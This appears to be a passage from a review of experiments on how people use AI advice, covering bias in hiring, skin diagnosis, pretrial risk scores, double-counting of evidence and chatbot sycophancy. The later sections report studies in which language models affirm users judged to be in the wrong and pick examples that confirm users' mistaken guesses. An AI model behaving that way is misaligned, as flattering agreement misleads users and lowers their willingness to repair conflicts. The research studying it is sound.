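Wilson and colleagues also tried a possible remedy, the implicit association test, which some employers use in unconscious-bias training. In this timed task, people sort words and pictures with two keys. People who sort faster when high status shares a key with White people than when it shares one with Black people are scored as associating high status more strongly with White people. Participants' scores did not help to predict their hiring choices, but it may have mattered when they took the test.

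Participants who took the test before the hiring tasks made less stereotyped choices than those who took it afterwards. Their preference for Black and Hispanic candidates for high-status jobs was about 13 points higher, and their preference for Asian candidates for low-status jobs was lower by a similar amount. The overall interaction between test order and job status was statistically significant, but none of the pairwise comparisons was, so the 13-point difference is better read as a trend than an established effect.

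Even if the trend is real, it does not show that the test protects people from a biased AI. The shift was an average over all the hiring tasks, including the one without AI, and the researchers reported no significant interaction between test order and the AI's recommendations. Sorting faces by race and status may also have hinted at the study's purpose, which the researchers had concealed. An employer could reasonably try the test as a reminder about stereotypes, but has little reason to rely on it to stop staff from copying an AI.

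### Tasks with a right answer

In *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring*, Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2022) gave online workers a task in which following bad advice led to mistakes. Participants read eight real biographies, without names, and had to pick the four people who worked in a given occupation, such as surgeon. The other four worked in an occupation that is easily confused with it, such as physician. Men and women were equally represented. Participants worked alone or with recommendations from a neural network, a simpler model based on word counts, or a program that chose at random.

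The researchers measured bias as the share of women who were the right choice that participants picked, minus the same share for men. The table gives this gap in percentage points, and a positive number means a gap in favour of women. An asterisk marks a gap that differed reliably from zero.

| Occupation | People alone | Neural network alone | People with neural network | Word-count model alone | People with word-count model | People with random advice |
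|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paralegal | +9* | +11* | +3 | +23* | +15* | +7 |
| Teacher | +10* | +3 | +2 | +4 | +7 | +3 |
| Surgeon | −6 | −7* | −3 | −16* | −16* | −13* |

Peng and colleagues conclude that the neural network reduced human bias and the word-count model increased it. They call the neural network unbiased, although their results show it had reliable gaps for paralegals, surgeons and physicians. For paralegals, people using the network had a smaller gap than either people or the network alone. With the word-count model, the users' gap for surgeons was exactly the same as the model's, which looks like copying. But random advice produced a gap almost as large, so the model may not have caused all of it. The researchers tested whether each gap differed from zero, but not whether the gaps had changed, so both the improvement and the harm are less certain than their conclusion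 suggests.

The difference in how often people followed the two models is clearer. When the word-count model was wrong, participants followed it 70% to 81% of the time, depending on the occupation, compared with 50% to 66% for the neural network, even though the screens looked identical. Peng and colleagues think people may find word-based choices easier to understand, but participants saw no explanations, so this is a guess. Participants were also more accurate with the word-count model in all six occupations, so an employer who compared only accuracy would have chosen it, even though it left larger gender gaps for paralegals and surgeons.

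People accepted the AI's bad recommendations even when there was a right answer, probably because they often could not tell what it was. Without the AI, they picked 52% to 61% of the right candidates, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

### Corrections by people who did not notice the bias

Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach made errors easier to see. Most of their 260 participants had no experience in human resources. Participants viewed eight applicants on one screen, each with a photo, a short career history and a score. In the biased version, Turkish applicants scored 10% lower than Germans with equivalent qualifications. Participants could change any score with a slider.

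Participants made more changes when the scores were biased. Across the whole sample, they tended to raise the scores of Turkish applicants and lower those of Germans. The effect was small. The presence of bias explained less than 2% of the variation in how much people edited, and some participants moved scores in the opposite direction. No group judged the applicants without scores, so the experiment cannot show whether the corrected decisions were fairer than unaided ones.

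Only 54 of the 130 people in the biased version said afterwards that the algorithm had favoured Germans, compared with 15 of the 130 in the unbiased version. People who had edited the scores more were no more likely to report the bias. Many may have corrected individual scores that looked wrong without noticing that the errors consistently favoured Germans. These corrections help the applicants being assessed, but users who have not noticed the pattern have no reason to report it or look for it next time.

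### Professional recruiters and lenders

In an experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had already completed an arithmetic task or played a game about repaying money. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed.

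The professionals followed the AI only weakly. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Their choices still moved in the AI's direction, from favouring women without AI to favouring men with an AI that strongly favoured men.

These two results are compatible because small effects add up when they all favor the same group. Suppose, with invented figures, that professionals working alone choose the woman in 53 of 100 pairs of equally good men and women. If the AI switches five of those choices to the man, they choose the woman in only 48 pairs and now favor men overall. People who rely only weakly on an AI can therefore still let its bias into their decisions.

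The researchers had told the professionals that this AI took gender and nationality into account and that relying on it could lead them to discriminate, but they followed it as readily as others followed an AI that ignored both. The warning was evidently not enough to deter them, at least when most participants would have earned more by always following the discriminatory AI than by relying on their own judgement. In later interviews, professionals said they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI. Only 13 people took part in that stage, but their answers suggest that employers need to tell staff whether fairness or the company's interests should come first.

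The experiment may also understate how much professionals rely on AI at work. Before choosing, each participant stated which kinds of applicant they preferred and saw those preferences in a table. This reminder could have made them more likely to stick to their own criteria.

In real hiring, recruiters can also add a bias that the algorithm lacks. Bursell and Roumbanis (2024), in *After the algorithms*, compared traditional and algorithmic recruitment at one of Sweden's largest food retailers as it switched to the algorithmic system. Diversity fell under the new system, and they attribute this mainly to how recruiters interacted with the algorithm, not to bias in the algorithm.

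In the Nordic Labour Journal's *AI in recruitment*, Bursell describes a hiring process in which applicants filled in a questionnaire and took tests, and an algorithm gave managers a list of those who qualified. People with non-European names were on the list in proportion to their numbers, and their test results were no worse than other people's. Managers then rejected a disproportionate share of them, although they invited women in proportion to their numbers on the list. The outcome had been more diverse when recruiters controlled the whole process.

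The list was proportionate, so the managers could not have copied an ethnic bias from it. Bursell suggests that recruiters may have had their own ways of creating diversity under the old system, but the study did not identify the cause. The company did not assign applicants to the two systems at random, so other differences between them may have contributed.

### Why the results differ

Studies disagree partly because not all of them compare people's final decisions with both the decisions people make without AI and the AI's own recommendations.

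| Study | Compared with decisions without AI | Compared with the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson and colleagues | Much larger racial gap | Similar at moderate bias, smaller at severe bias |
| Peng and colleagues, neural network | Mostly smaller gender gaps | Smaller |
| Peng and colleagues, word-count model | Mostly larger gender gaps | Mixed |
| Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach | Not measured | Partly corrected |
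| Gaudeul and colleagues | Gender gap reversed | Smaller |
| Bursell and Roumbanis | Less diversity | Ethnic gap added by managers |

The form of the advice probably matters too. The AI in Wilson and colleagues' experiment recommended some candidates and left out others. Any short list omits good people, so leaving out a Black candidate with a strong résumé does not look like an error. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach's participants could see when two similar careers got different scores, such as 80 and 70, and could correct the scores with a slider. This may explain why they resisted more. But the two experiments also differed in country, ethnic groups and type of job, and neither varied only the form of the advice.

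Limited time may be another reason. Wilson and colleagues allowed about a minute per qualified candidate, to match the pace of real résumé screening. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) compared recruiters searching a CV database themselves, automatic matching, and a combination of the two on a working recruitment platform. The recruiters' lists were fairer by gender than those from the AI alone, and more human deliberation was associated with fairer outcomes. This is encouraging, but the vacancies that recruiters deliberate over for longer may also differ in other ways. An employer could test whether extra time helps by giving recruiters more of it on a random half of its vacancies and comparing the shortlists.

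## Can an even-handed AI still lead to unequal decisions?

The managers at the Swedish food retailer made unequal decisions from a proportionate list. People can also make unequal decisions when they use a diagnostic program that is equally accurate for everyone, or a risk score that ignores race. The effect on each group depends on both how good the advice is and how people use it.

Suppose a program suggests the right diagnosis for 60% of the patients in each of two groups. A correct suggestion helps a patient only if the doctor accepts it and would otherwise have been wrong. A doctor who knows what a disease looks like in the first group but not in the second will recognise more of the correct suggestions for the first group, and may accept more of the wrong ones for the second. The first group then benefits more, although the program is equally accurate for both and the doctor may have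 no prejudice. Prejudice can also make the benefits unequal if a user finds a warning more believable when it concerns a group with a bad reputation.

Even-handed advice can also narrow a gap. If a recruiter favours men but gives a neutral recommendation some weight, equal for every applicant, the final choices will favour men less. This may be why the neutral AI in Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment reduced gender bias, though it left the nationality bias in place.

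### Equal accuracy on light and dark skin

In *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024) showed doctors in 39 countries photographs from a set of 364 images of 46 skin diseases. About a third of the images showed dark skin. The doctors included 389 dermatologists and 459 primary-care physicians. For each image, the doctor typed up to three possible diagnoses, with the most likely first. If the doctor's answer differed from a neural network's, the doctor then saw the network's suggestion and could ignore it, add it to the list or put it at the top.

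The researchers had trained the network on varied images so that it would work equally well across skin tones. On the eight diseases that made up most of the set, it was right for 58% of the images of dark skin and 56% of those of light skin. The table shows how accurate the doctors were on the same eight diseases.

| | Dermatologists | Primary-care physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Leading diagnosis right, alone | 27% | 13% |
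| Leading diagnosis right, with the network | 36% | 22% |
| Right diagnosis anywhere on the list, alone | 37% | 17% |
| Right diagnosis anywhere on the list, with the network | 60% | 47% |

These are large gains, though the task favoured the network. The network chose from the eight diseases and "other", while the doctors did not know which diseases would appear.

Doctors were less accurate on dark skin even before they saw the network's suggestions. Among primary-care physicians, the gap in the accuracy of leading diagnoses was about three percentage points, and the network's help widened it by another five. These physicians still became more accurate on dark skin, but perhaps half as much as on light skin. Among dermatologists, Groh and colleagues found no statistically significant widening.

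The evidence on whether expertise protected the dermatologists is mixed. The researchers compared how much the gap widened in each profession. For leading diagnoses, the difference was four points, which could easily be chance. When they counted a right diagnosis anywhere on the list, the difference was eight points and statistically significant.

One possible explanation, from Groh and colleagues, is that a suggestion prompts doctors to consider a disease they may not be able to rule out, and generalists may know less about what they can rule out on dark skin. Lyme disease, for example, typically causes a red or pink bull's-eye rash on light skin, but the rash can look brown, black or purple on darker skin. A physician who has seen the rash only on light skin might reject a correct suggestion of Lyme disease for a patient with dark skin.

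Other results from the experiment fit this explanation. Two-thirds of the primary-care physicians said they had not had enough training in diagnosing skin disease in patients of colour, compared with a third of the dermatologists. Primary-care physicians whose patients were mostly or all white were seven percentage points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin when they worked alone. Both groups rarely gave up a correct leading diagnosis for a wrong suggestion. They accepted wrong suggestions more often when all their own diagnoses were wrong. In those cases, primary-care physicians put a wrong suggestion first 14% of the time, compared with 10% for dermatologists.

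The explanation based on what the doctors knew remains a hypothesis, because the researchers did not vary that knowledge. Alternatively, the network may have been equally accurate for both skin tones but less useful for dark skin. If its correct answers on dark skin were more often for images that physicians could already diagnose, it would have helped them less with the others. Researchers could test the two explanations by training a random half of the physicians to diagnose conditions on dark skin before they use the network.

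The setting also limits how far the result applies to clinics. For each case, doctors had a single photograph and could not ask about symptoms, look at the patient's history or adjust the lighting. This is similar to assessing a photo that a patient has sent in, but not to examining the patient in person. Doctors also learned the right answer after every image, which rarely happens so quickly in practice.

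### Risk scores and the race of the defendant

After an arrest, a US court has to decide whether to release the defendant before trial. Many courts use a score that estimates the risk that the defendant will miss the trial or be arrested again. In the first of two experiments with such scores, *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019) asked 554 online workers to estimate this risk for defendants from past court records. Each worker estimated the risk for 25 defendants in steps of 10 percentage points, and earned more for accurate estimates. All the defendants had been released, so the researchers knew whether each one had missed trial or been arrested again.

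The researchers built their own score from the defendant's age, type of offence, previous arrests and convictions, and missed court dates. They left out race and gender, as developers of such scores usually do, but the workers saw both in the defendant's profile, as a judge would. A randomly chosen group of the workers also saw the score.

The researchers measured the score's influence by taking the gap between the average estimate made without the score and the score itself, then calculating what fraction of that gap people moved when they saw the score. The influence is 0 for someone who ignores the score and 1 for someone who copies it. The average was 0.61.

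When the score was lower than people's unaided estimate, its influence was almost the same for Black and white defendants (0.61 and 0.60). When the score was higher, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white ones. For example, if people would have put a defendant's risk at 30% on their own and the score was 40%, they would end up at about 37% for a Black defendant and 35% for a white one.

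Higher scores raised the average estimate by 7.5 points for Black defendants and 6.3 points for white ones, a difference that was small in practice and not statistically significant. It became significant when the researchers treated every prediction as a separate observation, but that test probably overstates the evidence because many of those predictions concern the same defendant.

Green and Chen overstate their findings when they write that use of the score led to higher predictions for Black defendants and lower ones for white defendants. Lower scores reduced people's estimates by 14 points on average for both groups. With the score, predictions for both groups were also more accurate and produced fewer false alarms. For each group, the improvement closed roughly 59% of the gap between people's unaided accuracy and the score's.

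The people who saw the score also adjusted it differently for Black and white defendants. They went above it in 30% of their predictions about Black defendants and 22% of those about white defendants, and below it in 29% and 37%, respectively. Race did not reliably predict these adjustments once the researchers took other characteristics into account. Previous arrests, convictions and missed court dates did, and Black defendants had more of all three on average. The score already included these factors, so people were in effect counting a defendant's record twice, and hiding race from the profile would not prevent this.

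This score was calibrated, but it was even-handed only in a limited sense because, like COMPAS, it gave more false alarms for Black defendants. Among defendants who kept to their conditions, people using the score placed 18% of Black defendants and 9% of white defendants in the high-risk half of the scale. The score's own errors, rather than how people used it, could account for much of that gap.

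### Does it help to show the score differently?

The second experiment, reported in Green and Chen's *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, assigned 1,156 online workers to six versions of the same pretrial task, which varied whether and how they saw the score. One group worked without a score, and another simply saw it. A third group started with the score filled in as the default answer, and a fourth gave an estimate before seeing the score. A fifth was also shown which facts had pushed the score up or down, and a sixth was told after each prediction what the defendant had done.

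In all five versions with a score, higher scores influenced people more when the defendant was Black, although the difference was statistically reliable in only three. The difference was much larger than in the first experiment. Among people who simply saw the score, the influence of higher scores was 0.50 for Black defendants and 0.12 for white ones.

Making an estimate before seeing the score helped most, cutting the racial difference in the score's influence by 82%, from 0.38 to 0.07. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit, because the researchers measured influence in this version from each person's own first estimate, but in the other versions from the average estimate of people who had no score. Any racial difference in the first estimates would therefore not count as the score's influence. But the researchers also measured how far people's final answers were from the score,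 using the same method for every version. The racial difference in that distance fell by 74%, from 2.3 points to 0.6. People who estimated first were also the most accurate.

The two other sensible-sounding ideas did worse. When people saw the facts behind the score, their predictions relative to the score were still higher for Black defendants than for white ones, although seeing them should have discouraged people from counting a criminal record twice. Feedback produced the largest racial difference, 4.1 points, and people who received it were no more accurate than those who had no score. The feedback was always yes or no, because a defendant either violates the conditions or does not, and many people responded by predicting 0% or 100%.

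A court or a bank could easily ask staff to record their own judgement before they see a score, but this may not keep decisions equal. Doctors in the skin-disease experiment gave their own diagnosis first, and the gap among primary-care physicians still widened. Estimating first may stop people from using a score to justify a suspicion, but it can't give them knowledge they lack.

These participants were all laypeople who made predictions and never had to decide whether to jail anyone. Judges know more about the task and may trust scores less, so only data from real courts can show whether they also respond unevenly.

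### Advice that fits a stereotype

People can follow advice unevenly whether it comes from a computer or a person. In two experiments, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc gave participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. Some believed the prediction came from an algorithm, and others believed it came from a human expert.

The first experiment found no automation bias, in the sense that people did not follow the algorithm more than the expert, though they may not have checked either carefully. The second experiment confirmed the lack of automation bias and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. People were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and this tendency did not differ significantly between predictions from an algorithm and those from an expert.

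If that is right, an organisation's staff may discriminate as before even after it replaces a human adviser with a fair algorithm. The algorithm would neither cause the discrimination nor prevent it, and staff could now point to a neutral source for the decisions they were inclined to make.

A third experiment, with Dutch civil servants, again found no automation bias, and this time no selective adherence either. It took place shortly after a scandal in which Dutch authorities relied on a discriminatory algorithm to check childcare benefits. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal made civil servants more alert to discrimination. This is plausible, but civil servants may also differ from other citizens in their training or in how they answer questions about ethnicity. In either case, the null result shows that selective adherence does not occur in every group of users and every setting.

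*‘Just like I thought’* (2023) describes an experiment in which Dutch police officers used a mock predictive policing system. They trusted and followed its recommendations when these matched their professional intuition, and explanations made no difference to their trust. The experiment did not examine the ethnicity of suspects, but it suggests a limit on how far a fair AI can correct bias, because officers are least likely to follow its recommendations when these contradict a biased hunch.

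### Warning people about bias in parole decisions

If people use even-handed advice unevenly, a reminder about bias might help them be more careful. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a fairness explanation, a chart that shows which group an AI disadvantages, by how much, and which facts about a person contribute to the bias. The participants were 48 people in the United States with no expertise in parole, half Black and half white, with equal numbers of men and women.

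Participants read profiles of prisoners and decided whether to grant parole. The researchers based the profiles on real court records but copied each criminal history across both sexes and both races, so that no group was more likely to reoffend. Each participant made decisions alone, with a recommendation to grant or deny parole, and with both a recommendation and the chart. The order of these three conditions varied.

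The recommendations were even-handed by design. The AI recommended parole half the time for each combination of sex, race and later reoffending. It was therefore right only half the time, so its recommendations provided no useful information. The bias values in the chart were also simulated, using a random-number generator. The chart could remind people that an AI may be biased, but it provided no accurate information about this AI's bias.

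Daish and colleagues calculated each participant's gap between Black and white prisoners, and between men and women, on five measures. The gaps were smallest with the chart. Seven of the ten comparisons across the three conditions were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The researchers conclude that the chart made decisions fairer than unaided ones and marginally fairer than recommendations alone. Accuracy stayed at about 60% in all three conditions. Ease-of-use ratings fell from 76 out of 100 without AI to 65 with the chart.

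But participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with recommendations and 32 with the chart. The researchers ignored the direction of each person's gap, so chance errors could not cancel out across participants. Someone who judges four Black and four white prisoners, and is right about three of the Black prisoners and two of the white ones, has a 25-point gap in accuracy without necessarily being biased. Such chance gaps get smaller as people make more decisions.

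The last row of the table shows the average accuracy gap that chance alone would produce among people who are right 60% of the time regardless of a prisoner's race or sex. All figures are in percentage points.

| Average gap per participant | Alone (8 decisions) | With balanced recommendations (16) | With recommendations and chart (32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, by race | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
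| Accuracy, by sex | 24.5 | 17.2 | 11.0 |
| Parole denials, by race | 27.1 | 18.8 | 14.4 |
| Parole denials, by sex | 22.9 | 18.8 | 11.7 |
| Accuracy, expected from luck alone | 27 | 19 | 14 |

In every condition, the gaps in accuracy are no larger than chance would produce, and they shrink in the same way. Daish and colleagues write that they ran a simulation before the study and found no significant effect from the unequal numbers of decisions. That result is hard to reconcile with these averages.

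Luck would also explain why the gaps between men and women shrank about as much as those between Black and white prisoners, which puzzled the researchers because the chart was only about ethnic bias. Participants agreed with the balanced recommendations only 59% of the time, and they would have agreed 50% of the time by ignoring them, so the recommendations are unlikely to have had enough influence to remove a third of the participants' bias.

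The study therefore gives little reason to believe that fairness explanations reduce bias, though it doesn't show that they fail. A much better test would repeat the study with the same number of decisions in each condition, preferably with an AI accurate enough to be worth following and a chart that shows its real errors. Participants would also need to understand the chart. In this study, they identified the size of the displayed bias 65% of the time and the disadvantaged group 60% of the time.

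### When even-handed advice narrows a gap

Even-handed advice is most likely to narrow a gap when people are biased on their own, but can judge the advice equally well for both groups and give it similar weight for both. This may explain why gender gaps were smaller among people who used Peng and colleagues' neural network. In a 2026 dermatology study, balanced AI also narrowed disparities between skin tones. The gap is more likely to widen when users know less about one group, as may have been true of the primary-care physicians, or when they find unfavorable advice more convincing for one group than for the other.

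An AI can widen the gap between groups and still help the disadvantaged group. Without the network, the primary-care physicians would have had a smaller gap in accuracy between skin tones, but they would have diagnosed both less accurately. A clinic in that position has better options than removing the network, such as training its generalists on dark skin or sending uncertain cases to a dermatologist. The case for removal is stronger in hiring, where shortlisting one applicant usually means rejecting another.

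A score may also widen a gap in decisions between groups, even when people use it the same way for everyone. Judges must weigh the risk of releasing a defendant against other things, including the defendant's liberty. Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, argue that more accurate predictions may not lead to better decisions if a score makes people care more about risk and less about everything else. In the court records behind their pretrial experiments, 33% of released Black defendants and 26% of released white defendants had missed a court date or been arrested again. A judge who became more cautious about risk could therefore detain disproportionately more Black defendants, even if the score were perfectly calibrated and the judge trusted it equally for both groups.

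An organisation can check whether its own gap between groups is growing or shrinking by comparing how often staff accept correct advice, and how often they accept wrong advice, for each group. This requires cases with known answers, such as old scans with a confirmed diagnosis, and enough from each group that a few lucky guesses do not determine the result.

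## Can agreement from an AI strengthen a bias the user already holds?

Advice that matches what someone already thinks can make them more confident, which can change what they do. A doctor who was fairly confident of a diagnosis may skip a further test once an AI suggests the same diagnosis. If bias shaped the doctor's view, the AI's agreement makes that bias harder to correct.

Agreement from an AI can strengthen a user's bias in two ways. First, a chatbot may agree with a view because the user's question reveals it. Second, an AI may reach the same view as the user because it used the same evidence, and the user may count its agreement as independent support. Even a risk score that has no information about the user's opinion can mislead people in the second way.

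### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose a recruiter reads an applicant's file and is 70% sure that the applicant would do the job badly. An AI that has read the same file also estimates 70%, so each estimate gives odds of 7 to 3. If both outcomes were equally likely at the start, the odds from independent pieces of evidence can be multiplied, so a recruiter who treats the AI's estimate as independent gets 49 to 9, or about 84%. But the AI has added no evidence, so the right answer is still 70%. If a second program also estimated 70% from the same file, and the recruiter treated that as independent too, the result would be about 93%.

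The AI's agreement is weak evidence that the recruiter is right if the recruiter may have misread the file, and stronger evidence if the AI has used information the recruiter lacks, such as records of how similar people did in the job.

Now suppose the file supports a figure of only 50%, and both the recruiter and the AI have marked the applicant down for an irrelevant career break. The recruiter alone is wrong by 20 points, and double-counting increases the error to 34 points. If the recruiter rejects people only when at least 80% sure, the AI's agreement leads the recruiter to reject an applicant they would otherwise have interviewed.

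Double-counting can also reverse a decision. Suppose a scan points to a disease with odds of 7 to 3, and a physical examination points against it with odds of 3 to 1. A doctor who combines them correctly puts the chance of disease at 44%. An AI given only the scan outputs 70%. If the doctor treats this output as new evidence, they count the scan twice and their estimate rises to 64%.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) describes an error that economists call correlation neglect. People make this error when they treat an AI's recommendation as independent of their own information even though both draw on shared evidence. The paper's example is a physician who does not realise that a recommendation already takes key test results into account.

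### Why a better AI can make the decision worse

The same research group, mostly at MIT, developed the idea in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, November 2026), which combines a mathematical model with a reanalysis of an existing experiment. In the model, a person and an AI each hold some clues to a yes-or-no question. The overlap is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. Trust is the weight the person gives the AI's evidence, where 1 means no discount. Someone who completely neglects correlation gives that evidence the same weight regardless of the overlap.

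The AI can then make such a person less accurate only if the overlap is greater than 1 − trust/2. With full trust, the person must already have more than half of the AI's clues. The AI must also be less capable than the person, which in the model means having fewer clues.

The table applies the model's formulas to a person who is right 76% of the time when deciding alone, trusts the AI fully and already has 90% of the AI's clues.

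| Accuracy of the AI alone | Accuracy of the person with the AI |
|---|---|
| 50% (no information) | 76.0% |
| 65% | 75.1% |
| 74% | 76.0% |
| 77% | 76.8% |

As the AI improves from 50% to 65%, the person gets worse. The AI adds almost nothing new, but the person counts a growing number of familiar clues twice and gives too little weight to the rest. Once the AI has most of the person's clues, nearly all of them count double, so their relative weights are about right again. Beyond 77%, the AI alone does better than the person using it.

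The loss in this example is less than one percentage point, and with complete overlap it would be at most about 1.3 points. MIT's announcement of the work, *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* (Zewe, 2026), opens with the claim that even the most capable AI won't improve accuracy if people don't realise it is telling them what they already know. That claim is stronger than the model supports. In the model, an AI at least as capable as the person never makes that person less accurate, though the AI might have done better alone.

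In the model, the clues are noisy but not systematically wrong, and people aren't divided into groups, so it predicts a loss of accuracy rather than discrimination. A prejudice shared by the user and the AI, as in the career-break example, could do more damage because it would count against the same applicants every time.

Kong and colleagues tested the model on data from ChatBench, an experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Workers answered each question and stated their confidence, saw a response from GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b, and then answered again. The reanalysis covers 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 workers.

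AI support raised workers' accuracy from 61% to 82%, but they gave the AI only about a quarter of the weight they should have under the model. Workers with GPT-4o were right 85% of the time, compared with 88% for GPT-4o alone. Workers with Llama did about as well as Llama alone.

These workers trusted the AI so little that double-counting could hardly have hurt them. At that level of trust, the model predicts harm only if the overlap exceeds about 86%, and Kong and colleagues estimate it at 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama. They also rule out complete correlation neglect, but they can't tell from the data how far people allowed for the overlap. The reanalysis is good evidence that people gave the AI too little weight, but it is still only a prediction that double-counting can make a better AI harmful. Bansal and colleagues, in work that Amin and colleagues cite, showed that updates that make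 an AI more accurate can hurt a team's performance in another way, by increasing over-reliance.

The overlap in evidence may be much greater at work, where a recruiter and an AI often read the same CV and a radiologist and an AI look at the same scan. Amin and colleagues also cite a study by Agarwal and colleagues in which AI predictions sometimes worsened radiologists' diagnoses because the radiologists combined them badly with their own information. Telling users which evidence a recommendation is based on would address double-counting more directly than telling them how accurate the AI is.

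### Chatbots that take the user's side

Sycophancy is the tendency of a chatbot to agree with, flatter or validate its user without good reason. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) measured how common sycophancy is and how it affects people. The researchers put 11,587 personal questions and statements to 11 language models, which affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The set included 2,000 Reddit forum posts in which readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The models' responses sided with the writer in 51% of these cases.

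Three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States tested the effect. In two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a conflict taken from the forum, then read a reply that approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with an approving or disapproving chatbot for eight turns. Everyone then rated how far they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising.

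The table shows the average rating with the approving AI minus the average with the disapproving one, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | Participants | Being in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

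These effects are substantial for one short exchange, though they were smaller when people discussed their own lives. Neither the tone of the replies nor the label reliably changed the effects, even though participants trusted replies less when they were labelled as AI. The approving replies mentioned the other person's perspective less often, which may partly explain the effects.

The experiments do not show how much of the difference comes from approval, because disapproval may have made people doubt themselves while approval left their views unchanged. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition because participants often took neutral replies as approval. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes studies that do compare an affirming AI with one designed to stay impartial, and two of them add an AI that challenges the user. But if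 users take silence about a mistake as approval, an impartial chatbot is an imperfect baseline too. A group that makes the same judgement without any chat is a clearer baseline.

### More certain, but no closer to the truth

A chatbot can also support a mistaken view without praising it. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, consider a user who states a hypothesis and gets examples chosen to fit it. A user who assumes the examples are a fair sample will rationally become more confident with each one. But the examples depend on the user's hypothesis rather than on the world, so such users would on average get no closer to the truth.

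In one test of this, participants saw the number sequence 2-4-6 and had to guess the rule behind it, which was that all three numbers are even. Many people guess something narrower, such as "increases by two". If an AI replies with 8-10-12, it seems to confirm that guess, although the sequence fits both rules.

The researchers recruited 557 people, who worked through three rounds with a chatbot based on GPT-5.1. They assigned participants to five versions of it.

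| How the chatbot chose its sequences | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|
| At random from a list of even numbers | 29.5% |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% |
| No instruction, but told to praise the participant's thinking | 11.8% |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% |
| No instruction | 5.9% |

The ordinary chatbot did about as badly as the one that deliberately confirmed people's guesses, and it inflated their confidence about as much. The version told to praise people did no worse, so the choice of examples seems to have mattered more than the flattery. More people dropped out when the sequences were random, which makes the comparison less exact, but the fivefold difference in discovery is large.

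Results on political attitudes are less consistent. Batista and Griffiths cite experiments by Rathje and colleagues in which short conversations with a sycophantic AI made attitudes more extreme and more certain. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, note that standard models had no effect on attitudes in that research, and that explicitly sycophantic models had an effect only sometimes. Experiments with a chatbot instructed to flatter can therefore show that sycophancy is able to shift attitudes, but they don't measure the effect of ordinary products.

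Conlon and Schwardmann's own experiment is the strongest evidence against the idea that agreeable chatbots generally push people further in the direction they already lean. In the experiment, 1,510 people in the United States each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much money to invest in shares or give to a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning, then decided either without AI, after chatting with an ordinary chatbot, or after chatting with one told to make them feel confident in their leaning.

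The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's side. Yet it brought the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions closer together. Without AI, the gap between their average choices was 1.03 standard deviations, and the chatbot narrowed it by 0.22. Of 249 researchers who made predictions beforehand, 82% expected the gap to widen.

Agreement still had an effect. With the more sycophantic chatbot, 77% of the considerations supported the user, and the narrowing shrank to 0.03, which could be due to chance. Conlon and Schwardmann think chatbots give people useful information, and that people who are used to sycophancy partly discount it. Consistent with this, participants made smaller errors on questions with a right answer, and weekly AI users moved further from their initial leaning than other participants did.

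Participants also became more confident that their final choice was the best one, but their confidence that the right choice lay on their initial side did not rise, and if anything fell slightly. Researchers who asked only "How sure are you?" after the chat could therefore mistake better-informed confidence for a strengthened bias.

Whether agreement strengthens a bias seems to depend on how much else the chatbot contributes, which could explain why this result differs from that of the number puzzle. In the puzzle, participants depended on the chatbot for examples, and the examples it chose hid the mistake. In the decision tasks, the chatbot could state facts, raise an objection or mention a number close to the right answer.

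The studies' findings about what users want may also be compatible, because people may like some agreement without wanting ever more of it. Cheng and colleagues' participants rated the approving AI higher than the disapproving one and were more willing to use it again. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful than the ordinary one. The ordinary chatbot's tendency to agree is widespread. All 102 other models that Conlon and Schwardmann tested, including some from 2026, gave more support than opposition.

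### Strengthening a view or moving people to the AI's

An AI that agrees with someone may strengthen their view because it agrees with them, or because it pulls everyone towards its own position. Evaluators can distinguish these effects only if the AI also opposes some users.

| User's initial view | AI's position | If agreement strengthens views | If people move towards the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
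| For | For | More strongly for | More strongly for |
| For | Against | Little change | Less strongly for |
| Against | Against | More strongly against | More strongly against |
| Against | For | Little change | Less strongly against |

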